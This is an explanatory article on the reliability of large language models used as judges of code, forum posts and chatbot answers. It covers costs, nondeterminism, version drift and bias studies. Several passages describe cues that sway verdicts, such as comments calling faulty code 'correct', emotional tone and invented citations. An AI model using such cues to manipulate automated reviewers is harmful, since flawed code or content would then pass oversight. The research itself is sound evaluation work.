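# Large language models as judges of code, posts and model outputs: known reliability problems

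## What an LLM judge is and where it is used

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. An LLM judge is an LLM that is asked to evaluate something and return a verdict or a score. Software companies use LLM judges to review proposed code changes, researchers test them as moderators of online posts, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other models.

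LLM judging took its present form in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues used MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, to measure how closely a model's verdicts on chatbot answers matched human preferences. They also found that the judges favoured answers for their position, for their length, or because the judge had written them, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff recount in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

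### From prompt to verdict

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items to be judged, $C$ is the context, $P_\theta$ is the model with its trained parameters $\theta$, and $R$ is the result. With $n = 1$, the judge assesses a single item. With $n = 2$, it picks the better of two answers (a pairwise comparison). With a larger $n$, it ranks the items. The context is everything else in the prompt: the instructions, the rubric (the written criteria for judging), perhaps a few worked examples, any information shown alongside the item, and earlier turns if the judge has already assessed other items in the same conversation.

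The model receives all of this as one long text, so a stray remark about the item's author can affect the verdict as well as the rubric, though it shouldn't. Real tools put a lot into the context, for good reasons. Copilot code review, the reviewer built into the code-hosting site GitHub, reads linked issues and can carry what it found in one review into the next. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* explains that some code looks reasonable in isolation but doesn't do what the project requires.

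The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. Once the model has written its answer, often an explanation followed by a verdict, an ordinary program searches the text for the verdict. This search can fail if the model hasn't given a readable one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked small open models to choose between two pieces of code. One model specialised in code gave a readable "A" or "B" on about 99% of inputs, while a general-purpose model from the same family did so on about 44% and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. Missing verdicts were rare among the newer models that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

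Three small cases show the formats.

Suppose an LLM judge is checking whether a function correctly returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of even length, the median is the mean of the two middle values. The function sorts the list and returns the middle item, or the upper of the two middle items when the length is even. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The judge should answer that the function is incorrect, and a useful judge also gives the failing case.

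A judge moderating a forum might be given the forum's rules, including one against personal attacks, and asked which rule, if any, this comment breaks: "Third time you've posted this. Do you read anything before you type?" *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) presents this kind of task as multiple choice, with each rule as an option, plus "No rules broken". In some conditions, the judge also sees the five most similar past cases and how each was decided. The paper's test material for Facebook's hate-speech policy has 41 policy labels, so the list of options can be long.

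An LLM judge might receive a question and two chatbot answers, one that puts 3.8 above 3.11 and one that puts 3.11 above 3.8. In the setup of Lukassen and colleagues, the instructions list six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and tell the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The judge then writes a short explanation that ends with its choice.

The other common output is a score, such as a number from 1 to 5 with a description of each level. Commercial code review tools often give no overall verdict. Anthropic's tool comments on individual lines and tags each comment by severity, but neither approves nor blocks the change.

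### Why people use judges, and how much

Running code against tests is the best way to check it, and a careful human reader is the best check on a post or essay. People use LLM judges when neither is available. Zhao and colleagues point out that tests for real software are often incomplete and that nobody can review everything by hand. In coding agents (systems in which a model plans, writes and revises code over many steps), a judge may also rank candidate fixes before anyone compiles or runs them.

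Moderation has the same volume problem, and its rules also keep changing. A conventional classifier learns a fixed set of labels from examples, so a new rule can mean collecting new examples and adapting the model. An LLM can take the new rule as a paragraph of text, which is a large part of its appeal to Mazzoni and Failla. There is no test to run for which of two explanations is clearer.

AI now writes much of the code that needs review. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's own count of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. AI agents drafted 17% of them in March 2026 and over 40%, or 110 million, in September. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that reviewers were skimming many changes that needed a close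 reading.

The use of LLMs to review code has grown. GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) reported that over a million developers had tried Copilot's reviewer in just over a month when it left its trial phase in April 2025. Eleven months later it accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. According to Neowin's *Microsoft is using AI copilot internally for code reviews*, Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that its internal AI reviewer handled more than 600,000 pull requests a month, almost 90% of the company's total. In August 2026 GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that the tool would also handle automatically requested reviews of changes written by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent, so one model can now write a change and another can review it before any person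 has looked at it.

These figures measure use, and they come from companies with a product to sell. After Anthropic introduced its reviewer, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The increase shows that the tool comments on many pull requests, but not whether those comments are correct.

Mazzoni and Failla use research collections of posts from Reddit, Bluesky and other platforms to study moderation. Their results show how an LLM judge would handle such posts, but not how many posts platforms give to one.

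Model developers use LLM judges to sort training data as well as to grade answers. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes an ongoing collection of AI coding session records, about 148,000 so far, for training an in-house coding model. Each record must pass three questions before it is used for training. One run with a leading LLM as judge cost on the order of $1,000 and took about 73 hours of judging time.

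The price of using an LLM judge varies greatly with how much work it does. In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand pairwise verdicts from five LLMs released that year. Anthropic's reviewer, which sends several agents through the whole codebase, costs $15 to $25 per pull request and takes about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Some developers doubted that a busy team could afford it.

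### Typed decision models

Most of the cost of running a judge that writes text goes on text that a program discards. In autumn 2026 several companies began to sell typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The start-up TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, on 14 September. Its founder introduced it as a "System One model", after the psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking (Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). By early October Lukassen and colleagues could test eight such models through one service. OpenAI made its version generally available on 22 October.

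*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on building such a model, has a small example. A customer's parcel has arrived damaged, with two photos attached, and the question is what to do next: (A) refund, (B) replace, (C) escalate or (D) ask for more information. The prompt ends with the characters "Answer: (", so that the next token would have to be one of the four letters. A chatbot would write a letter. Here the software reads off how probable each letter was. If the network gives option $k$ the raw score $z_k$, the standard conversion is

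$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

with the sum running over the allowed options only. The wanted result in the example is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for a further question. One pass through the network is enough, whereas a written answer needs a pass for every token.

An ordinary LLM told to reply with one short, structured line doesn't count as a typed decision model, because it still generates that line token by token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires a dedicated output layer for decisions. *Our Own Jev* also includes models that read the letter probabilities of an unmodified LLM, as in the parcel example. This looser definition matches how people use the term.

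The questions come in three types: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a score on a described scale. *TypedBench* (2026) reports limits of 255 options for a choice and two to ten levels for a score. These types are enough for the moderator and the grader above. The code reviewer can use them to answer "no", but still has to write out the failing case.

Jev costs 4.2 cents per million tokens of input and OpenAI's model 10 cents, and neither company charges for output, as Willison notes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026). In practice that comes to very little per verdict:

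| Judges | Cost per 1,000 pairwise verdicts | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eight typed decision models | $0.02 to $0.20 | 0.25 to 2.9 seconds |
| Five LLM judges of 2026 | $0.31 to $7.28 | 2.8 to 5.8 seconds |

The figures are from Lukassen and colleagues, who put the typical LLM judge's cost at 37 times that of the typical typed model. Most of that gap comes from the explanation of 90 to 540 tokens that their prompt asked the LLMs to write, so a judge told to give only its verdict would be closer in cost. Longer inputs also raise the cost, as in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of decisions inside AI agents, where Jev cost $0.13 per thousand and OpenAI's model cost $0.29.

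Buyers of Jev give up an explanation of its decisions. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, finds this uncomfortable because if Jev marks a message as spam, nothing shows which words led to that decision. Willison also concedes that an LLM's stated reasons are not guaranteed to be accurate, so losing them may matter less than it seems for a pure yes-or-no task.

Jev can never return an answer outside the list, so Almeida's claim that it "*can't* hallucinate" is true in that narrow sense, but it can still assign a probability of 0.9 to the wrong option. The probabilities are not always reliable either. On one set of prompts, the confidence of a competing model, Solar Decide, averaged 90%, but its answers were right 67% of the time. Typed models also share many of the biases of text-writing judges.

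### Two ways to be wrong

A judge that accepts or rejects single items can err in two directions. A false rejection is correct code judged wrong, or an allowed post judged a violation. A false acceptance is faulty code judged correct, or a violating post judged allowed. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 functions, 200 of them faulty (the counts are invented):

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
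| 800 correct functions | 720 | 80 false rejections |
| 200 faulty functions | 40 false acceptances | 160 |

The judge is right on 880 of 1,000 cases, or 88%. That figure doesn't show the false rejection rate of 10% (80 of 800) or the false acceptance rate of 20% (40 of 200). It also doesn't show that 80 of the 240 rejections, one in three, are mistaken, which a developer would notice first.

If only 20 of the 1,000 functions are faulty and both error rates stay the same, the judge catches 16 faults and wrongly rejects 98 correct functions, so about six in seven of its rejections are false alarms. A judge that accepted everything would be 98% accurate and catch no faults. Accuracy therefore means little unless the share of bad items is also known, and most code and most posts are fine.

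The table also helps in interpreting companies' figures. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure covers only the right-hand column, and only the bad comments that engineers marked. It doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether developers fix a flagged problem before merging. These measures also leave out missed faults, but GitHub also tests its reviewer on code with known issues, which can reveal them.

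In a pairwise comparison neither term applies. The judge picks the better answer or the worse one.

### Consistent is not the same as right

An LLM judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, which takes only a second run to check. This is much easier than checking whether the verdict is correct, which requires comparing it with a test suite or with labels from people who looked carefully.

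The two are linked in one direction. Send every item to a judge twice and suppose only two verdicts are possible. Wherever the two runs differ, exactly one of them is wrong. So if $d$ is the share of items on which they differ and $w$ the share on which both are wrong, the average error rate is

$$e = w + \frac{d}{2}$$

An inconsistent judge therefore can't be very accurate, but a consistent judge can still be wrong to any degree, because $w$ has no similar upper limit.

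Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on everyday questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and found large gaps between how often the judges repeated their verdicts and how often they were right. Kev 4B, a small typed model, repeated 100% of its verdicts but was right on only 65%, where chance would give 50%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a text-writing judge, repeated 90.7% and was right on 72%. By the formula, its 9.3% of changed verdicts account for less than 5 of its 28 percentage points of error. It was wrong both times on roughly 23% of the questions, and resending them would not have revealed those errors. The true error rates may be somewhat lower, since some of the "rejected" answers could be as good as the preferred ones.

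Agreement between different judges has the same limit, because the judges may share a mistake. *Our Own Jev* reports a test in which two judges relabeled the team's coding sessions, which an LLM judge had labeled earlier. Among the sessions where the two new judges agreed, their label matched the earlier one in only 26.9%. The labeling had clearly changed, but the new judges' agreement doesn't show that their labels were correct.

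## Whether the same question gets the same verdict

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. The temperature setting $T$ controls how random the choice is. The software divides each raw score $z_k$ by $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities, so $e^{z_k}$ becomes $e^{z_k/T}$.

Suppose a judge gives the verdict "A" a raw score one point higher than "B". At a temperature of 1, a common default, the judge writes "A" in 73% of runs and "B" in 27%. At 0.5, the split is 88 to 12. At 0, the software can't divide the scores by the temperature, so it always takes the token with the highest score.

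A judge that writes an explanation first picks many tokens before it reaches the verdict. One run may open with a weakness of answer A and another with a weakness of answer B, and the rest of each explanation builds on its opening. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

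### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same prompt often produces different text even when no random picks are left. Anthropic's *Method*, the documentation page for the temperature setting, tells programmers not to expect identical text.

The verdict on the same question can depend on how busy the server is, because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1000 if the computer adds the 4s one at a time, because 1004 rounds back to 1000, but 1010 if it adds the 4s together first. A provider's server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) traces how the small differences then spread through the model's layers until they change a token.

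A rounding difference changes the output only when the top two tokens have almost the same score, but one such near-tie can be enough. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

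The same team wrote software that keeps the order of additions fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the software increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. A later version by another group cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Someone who rents a commercial model can't install such software. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem either, because the seed controls only the random picks, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

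### How often verdicts change

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare two answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10, but each judge also had 8 questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. It could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

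Yagubyan's estimate from the average, that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun, is too low. If 14% of the verdicts on a question are "B" and the rest "A", two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. Over all the questions, the share of disagreeing runs must be between 14% and 27%.

The test was hard because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the changes may come from position bias (a preference for an answer because of its place) rather than chance. At temperature 0, the 13.6% fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with one question still at 50%.

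Judges from late 2026 look much steadier in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, who sent each of 972 prompts twice with the answers in the same order:

| Judge | Temperature | Verdicts repeated, everyday questions | Verdicts repeated, maths and science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | default | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | default | 96.4% | 99.6% |
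| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | default | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0 | 95.4% | 98.5% |

GPT-4o, from 2024, falls in the middle of the list, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from newer models. Closely matched answers and the shuffled order probably account for much of the gap between the two studies. Temperature doesn't explain the ranking either. The three judges marked "default" accept no temperature setting, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, repeated more verdicts than either of the 2026 models run at temperature 0. Six of the eight typed decision models, which pick no tokens, repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the everyday questions.

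Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found an even wider spread among slightly older models at temperature 0. Each judge compared the same answers ten times. On one benchmark, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% of items for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are minimum figures, because the service may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the model again.

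Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on roughly seven items in eight. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. When Ayyagari used the verdicts to rank ten models, Gemini's top three and top five stayed the same in every run, because the changes in its verdicts largely cancelled out. A judge like this may be good enough for ranking models but still a poor way to decide a single disputed post.

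Verdicts seem to vary more in code review, though the samples are tiny. In *VeeReview* (2026), the open model Qwen3 32B scored 19 pull requests three times each and gave only 5 of them the same overall score every time. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a commercial coding agent reviewed seven malicious code changes twice each. Its two verdicts matched on all four of the easier changes but on only one of the three harder ones, which required comparing the change with related code elsewhere. A reviewer that searches a codebase can look in different places each time, so its runs can diverge more than those of a judge choosing between two short answers.

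### Updates to the model

A request sent next month may reach a different model under the same name. Some providers offer fixed versions, called snapshots, usually with a date in the name. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent, but the only name it lists is the undated "gpt-6-astra".

Using a dated model version may not be enough to keep a judge's verdicts consistent. One experiment in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 as the evaluator. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight in June. The researchers considered a silent update the only plausible explanation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a different model, also with a fixed version, reasoned before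 answering in 59% of runs at a low-effort setting in June but had stopped doing so by August.

Announced updates can change verdicts far more than rerunning the same version does. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favored accepting 82% of one sample, while Opus 5.5, released in September, favored accepting 12%. Of the 22 papers that both versions reviewed, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on one paper. On a random sample of 183 papers, the acceptance share fell by 52 percentage points.

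The two versions ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. Most of the change was therefore in how readily the judge rejected papers, and a cut-off score chosen for the old version would be useless for the new one.

A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Zhang and Yang found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) that a new Qwen model scored research proposals more leniently than its predecessor. A new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five version changes affected how strictly the judges scored, but not in a consistent direction.

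### How software reads the verdict

Software can search the written answer for the verdict or require a reply with a separate field for it. It can also compare how likely each allowed letter is to be the first token, as in the parcel example. With an ordinary LLM, this comparison assumes that the judge would have begun its answer with the verdict.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested that assumption on five open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw pairs of answers in both orders and was told to reply with exactly one character. Three Qwen3 models began with something other than either answer's letter on 12% to 49% of the pairs in a benchmark of difficult technical questions. On those pairs, the first-token reading still returns the more probable of the two letters, even though the judge's reply begins with neither.

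Swapping the order of the answers flipped the forced verdict on 89.7% of the 924 pairs where the judge had not committed itself in this way, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to write before its verdict was read. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, the judge had picked whichever answer came first.

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. A reading that always picks the first answer is 50% accurate, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other, and the judges' written verdicts on these pairs were also close to chance. Someone who checked only accuracy would therefore see little wrong with the reading, even though it overstates position bias.

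A judge that begins with one letter can also end up choosing the other. Villuri and colleagues found this on up to 5.5% of the pairs they checked. Small changes to the format also affected how often a judge began with a verdict. Qwen3-8B did so on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, but on 66% when they were A and B. All 924 pairs come from Qwen3 models, so the size of the effect may differ for other models. The findings also don't apply directly to typed decision models, which developers train to decide without writing.

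Searching the written text for a verdict can also go wrong. If a judge writes "A is better written, but B is correct, so B", a parser that takes the first letter it finds will record A. In a pilot test, Ayyagari lost about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, mostly because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Requiring a reply with a verdict field almost eliminated the losses.

The software also needs a rule for ties. When both options had a probability of 50%, three of the typed models that Lukassen and colleagues tested always returned A, the option shown first. One of them, Tev1, did this in 414 of 15,195 requests. The researchers excluded these answers because counting them would make ties look like a bias towards the first position.

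Leaving answers out can also distort a result, because the missing ones are rarely a random sample. In that study, most of the missing verdicts from text-writing judges concerned role-play with sexual content, which Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to judge. A moderation system would need decisions on those items.

In an invented example, a judge gives readable verdicts on 900 of 1,000 posts and gets 855 of them right. Of the other 100 posts, 60 break the rules. Dropping those 100 posts gives an accuracy of 95%. A parser that treats them as allowed adds 60 false acceptances and lowers accuracy to 89.5%, while one that treats them as violations adds 40 false rejections and lowers it to 91.5%. Assigning a default verdict to unreadable replies also inflates the repeat rate, because a judge whose replies were all unreadable would appear to repeat 100% of its verdicts.

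### Separating a real effect from chance

To find out whether a judge reacts to something irrelevant, researchers change that one thing and count how many verdicts change. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway. The excess is the flip rate $F$ minus the share $r$ of verdicts that change when the researchers simply send the identical prompt again:

$$E = F - r$$

If 95% of verdicts stay the same when the question is repeated verbatim and 89% stay the same when it is reworded, then $r$ is 5%, $F$ is 11%, and the excess is 6 percentage points. Without the repeat run, an evaluator would attribute all 11 points to the rewording.

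The excess slightly understates the effect. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that both the wording and chance reverse ends up where it started. If the wording reverses a share $q$ of verdicts, independently of chance, then

$$F = q(1-r) + (1-q)r, \qquad E = q(1-2r)$$

and an excess of 6 points means that $q$ is about 6.7%. Lukassen and colleagues keep the simpler difference because chance and the change under test may well act on the same close calls, so the assumption of independence is doubtful.

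Subtracting the verdict changes that happen by chance can reverse a comparison. The typical typed decision model had a lower flip rate than the typical LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests, but after this subtraction its rate was lower in only three. The LLM judges had looked worse largely because they changed more verdicts by chance.

Whether a difference could be luck also depends on the number of items. On 100 items, 11 changes against 5 could easily be luck, but 110 against 50 on 1,000 items almost certainly isn't. Yagubyan found that an equivalent wording of the instructions changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be chance, because there were few cases and the judges' verdicts on these questions already varied.

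### What a low repeat rate means for accuracy

A changed verdict proves that the judge made an error only when there is a single right verdict, as when it judges whether a function works. When two chatbot answers are about equally good, there may be no right verdict, and a judge that switches between them is less misleading than one that always picks the same winner.

Chance errors also shrink when several runs are combined. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of an item's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average of the five scores tracked the items' true levels equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88. In Yagubyan's experiment, a majority vote of 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 runs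 95% of the time on average. More runs can't correct the result if the verdict the judge tends to give is wrong.

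## Irrelevant features of the answer or code being judged

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change whether it works, and an annoyed tone doesn't make a correct answer to a sum wrong. To test whether an LLM judge ignores such features, researchers add or alter one, called the cue, while keeping the substance the same, and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change if the judge were run again on the same input, so when a study reports how many more change with the cue than on a repeat, that is the better figure. The test also assumes that the cue left the substance unchanged, which is easier to guarantee for code than for prose.

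### Comments, variable names and unused code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026), Moon, Hwang and colleagues asked eight models, released between 2023 and early 2025, to judge whether human solutions to problems from a beginners' programming contest were correct. They used 200 problems for each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one faulty solution to each problem. They removed the existing comments, then made six changes, one at a time. Four added comments that called the code correct, credited it to an expert, credited it to a beginner, or misdescribed what it does. The fifth replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and the sixth inserted a function that the program never calls.

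These are the results for GPT-4o on Python:

| Change to the code | Correct code accepted | Faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments misdescribing the code | 60.5% | 17.5% |

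The two columns mostly rise and fall together. This is a threshold shift, in which the judge says "correct" more or less readily but is no better at telling correct code from faulty code. Across correct and faulty solutions combined, GPT-4o was right 73.9% of the time with no comment, 71.6% with "correct code" and 71.5% with the wrong description. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't reflect most of the harm, since the wrong description also raised the false rejection rate from 15% to 40%.

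A shift in a judge's threshold for accepting code can look like an improvement. Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 49% of the correct Python solutions. Adding the comment "correct code" raised this to 83%, and overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because the judge had been too strict.

The misleading description changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average across languages and models, nearly always by pushing judges towards rejection. The claim of correctness always pushed them towards acceptance. It moved GPT-4o's figures by 5 to 12 points in the four languages other than Go, but the average change was 24.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. The beginner comment made judges stricter in 95% of cases (5.6 points on average), and random variable names made them more lenient in 80% (4.3 points). The expert comment had little effect.

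Adding one unused function to the code did not shift verdicts in a consistent direction, but adding several did. Adding eight made the code about six times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate rose from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct Python solutions and from 36.5% to 53.4% for faulty ones. Even two-letter random names in the code made this judge more lenient, and longer ones had a larger effect. Human readers would probably find such names harder to follow.

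Larger models were no less affected by the misleading description. It shifted GPT-4o by 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini by 16.1, and the gap between the two Llama models was similar.

The smallest of these effects may be due to chance. Each figure is based on about 200 solutions, and Moon and colleagues compare accuracies rather than individual verdicts, so a verdict that becomes wrong cancels out one that becomes right. A reviewer could fairly complain about the misleading description, but the judge is wrong to conclude that the code doesn't work.

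To see whether a judge would ignore comments if it had to test the code, Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases first and judge the code by them. The effect of the misleading description on correct code fell from 10.8 points to 3.3. The comment "correct code" still raised acceptance of correct code by 8.1 points, down from 8.4, and acceptance of faulty code by 6.7 points, down from 11.7. The judge also became much stricter, accepting 64% of correct solutions without any cue rather than 80%, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

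This is probably because the prompt doesn't run any code. The model writes an input and then has to predict what the program would return, with the comment still in its context. Running the tests would remove the problem, since comments don't affect how a program runs.

### Notes about the code

Zhao and colleagues left the code unchanged and added notes about the two candidate answers to the prompt, varying one kind of note at a time. They always gave the note being varied to the first answer, whether or not it was correct. The pairs came from a benchmark in which tests had already established which answer was correct.

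On the code-writing pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, picked the first answer 58% of the time when there was no note. That share rose to 92% when the note described a confident, constructive tone, 85% when it called the answer a refined revision, and 77% when it mentioned an expert handbook. It fell to 29% when the note described the answer as long and highly detailed. These shares are calculated from the accuracies the paper reports for the two answer orders. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, shifted in the same directions but by less, from 46% without a note to between 39% and 56% with one.

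The code model's swings are less surprising given that it could tell little from the code and had little besides the note to judge by. Without any note, it found the right answer on 53% of these pairs, barely better than guessing, while Qwen3-4B was right on about 71%. Some notes would also be useful evidence if true, such as the one saying that somebody had revised the answer for correctness.

The paper also reports results for a GPT model, but they can't count as separate evidence because independent measurements wouldn't match Qwen3-4B's so regularly. On the hard code-writing pairs, the GPT figure is exactly 20.35 points above Qwen3-4B's in all twelve rows. The other columns also show a constant gap, though of a different size, with the GPT figures capped at 97.5%. Until someone explains this pattern, the paper's other numbers deserve some caution too.

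### Twelve tests on the judges of 2026

The fullest evidence on current models comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who gave the same prompts to eight typed decision models and seven LLM judges, five from 2026 and two from 2024. They took nine of their twelve tests from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases that Jiayi Ye and colleagues published in 2025, and added the other three themselves.

The tests use the study's 439 everyday questions and 533 maths and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo had written two correct answers to each maths or science question, one clear and one muddled. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts.

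The study counts a judge as biased on a test only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its excess, the rate of wrong reactions beyond chance, lies above five percentage points. Statistical significance alone would be too weak a criterion, because most typed models almost never change a verdict on a repeat, so even a handful of changes is significant. Of 88 combinations of a typed model and a test, 81 were significant but only 43 met the five-point criterion. The choice of five points is a judgment call, but an emotional tone still biases all eight typed models when the threshold is two points or ten.

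The table gives the lowest and highest excess in each group, in percentage points, and the number of biased judges:

| Cue | Typed decision models | LLM judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 24 to 39 (8 of 8) | 29 to 38 (5 of 5) |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8 to 38 (7 of 8) | 26 to 35 (5 of 5) |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 8 to 18 (7 of 8) | 9 to 32 (3 of 5) |
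| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 3 to 27 (5 of 8) | 1 to 6 (0 of 5) |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 2 to 21 (3 of 8) | 1 to 6 (0 of 5) |
| Padding on the better answer | 2 to 14 (3 of 8) | 10 to 19 (5 of 5) |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 10 (1 of 8) | 0 to 3 (0 of 5) |
| Note on an assistant's identity, such as "Black" or "Female" | 2 to 9 (1 of 8) | 0 to 2 (0 of 5) |
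| Note on an assistant's favourite food | 1 to 6 (0 of 8) | 1 to 7 (1 of 5) |
| Note that an assistant is a software engineer | 2 to 5 (0 of 8) | −1 to 2 (0 of 5) |

One of the two remaining tests swaps the order of the answers. The other should change the verdict, because GPT-4-Turbo turned the better answer's reasoning into nonsense and kept its conclusion. The typical typed model switched to the other answer in 96% of cases and the typical LLM judge of 2026 in 93%, so these judges react to bad reasoning even when the final result is right.

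The software-engineer note is a control. Typed models changed about as many verdicts for it as for the identity notes, so the small effect of the identity notes came from adding any note at all. This doesn't show that the models treat these groups fairly, because real text reveals identity in other ways, such as names and dialect.

### Why the cue has to go on both answers

A judge can reward a cue or punish it. Rewarding it leads to wrong verdicts only when the cue sits on the worse answer, and punishing it only when it sits on the better one. A benchmark that puts citations only on worse answers would therefore make a judge that dislikes citations look more accurate than it is. CALM pads only the worse answers, which is why Lukassen and colleagues added tests with padding and citations on the better ones. The accuracies for the typical judge in each group show how much this matters:

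| Cue and judges | No cue | Cue on worse answer | Cue on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, typed models | 99% | 100% | 42% |
| Tone, LLM judges of 2026 | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Citation, typed models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Citation, LLM judges of 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Padding, typed models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Padding, LLM judges of 2026 | 97% | 98% | 85% |

Citations affected GPT-6.1 Sol the most. It chose the better answer in 59% of the original pairs, in 94% when a citation was added to the worse answer, and in 27% when one was added to the better answer. Its verdicts depended largely on which answer had the citation, and it usually chose the one without it.

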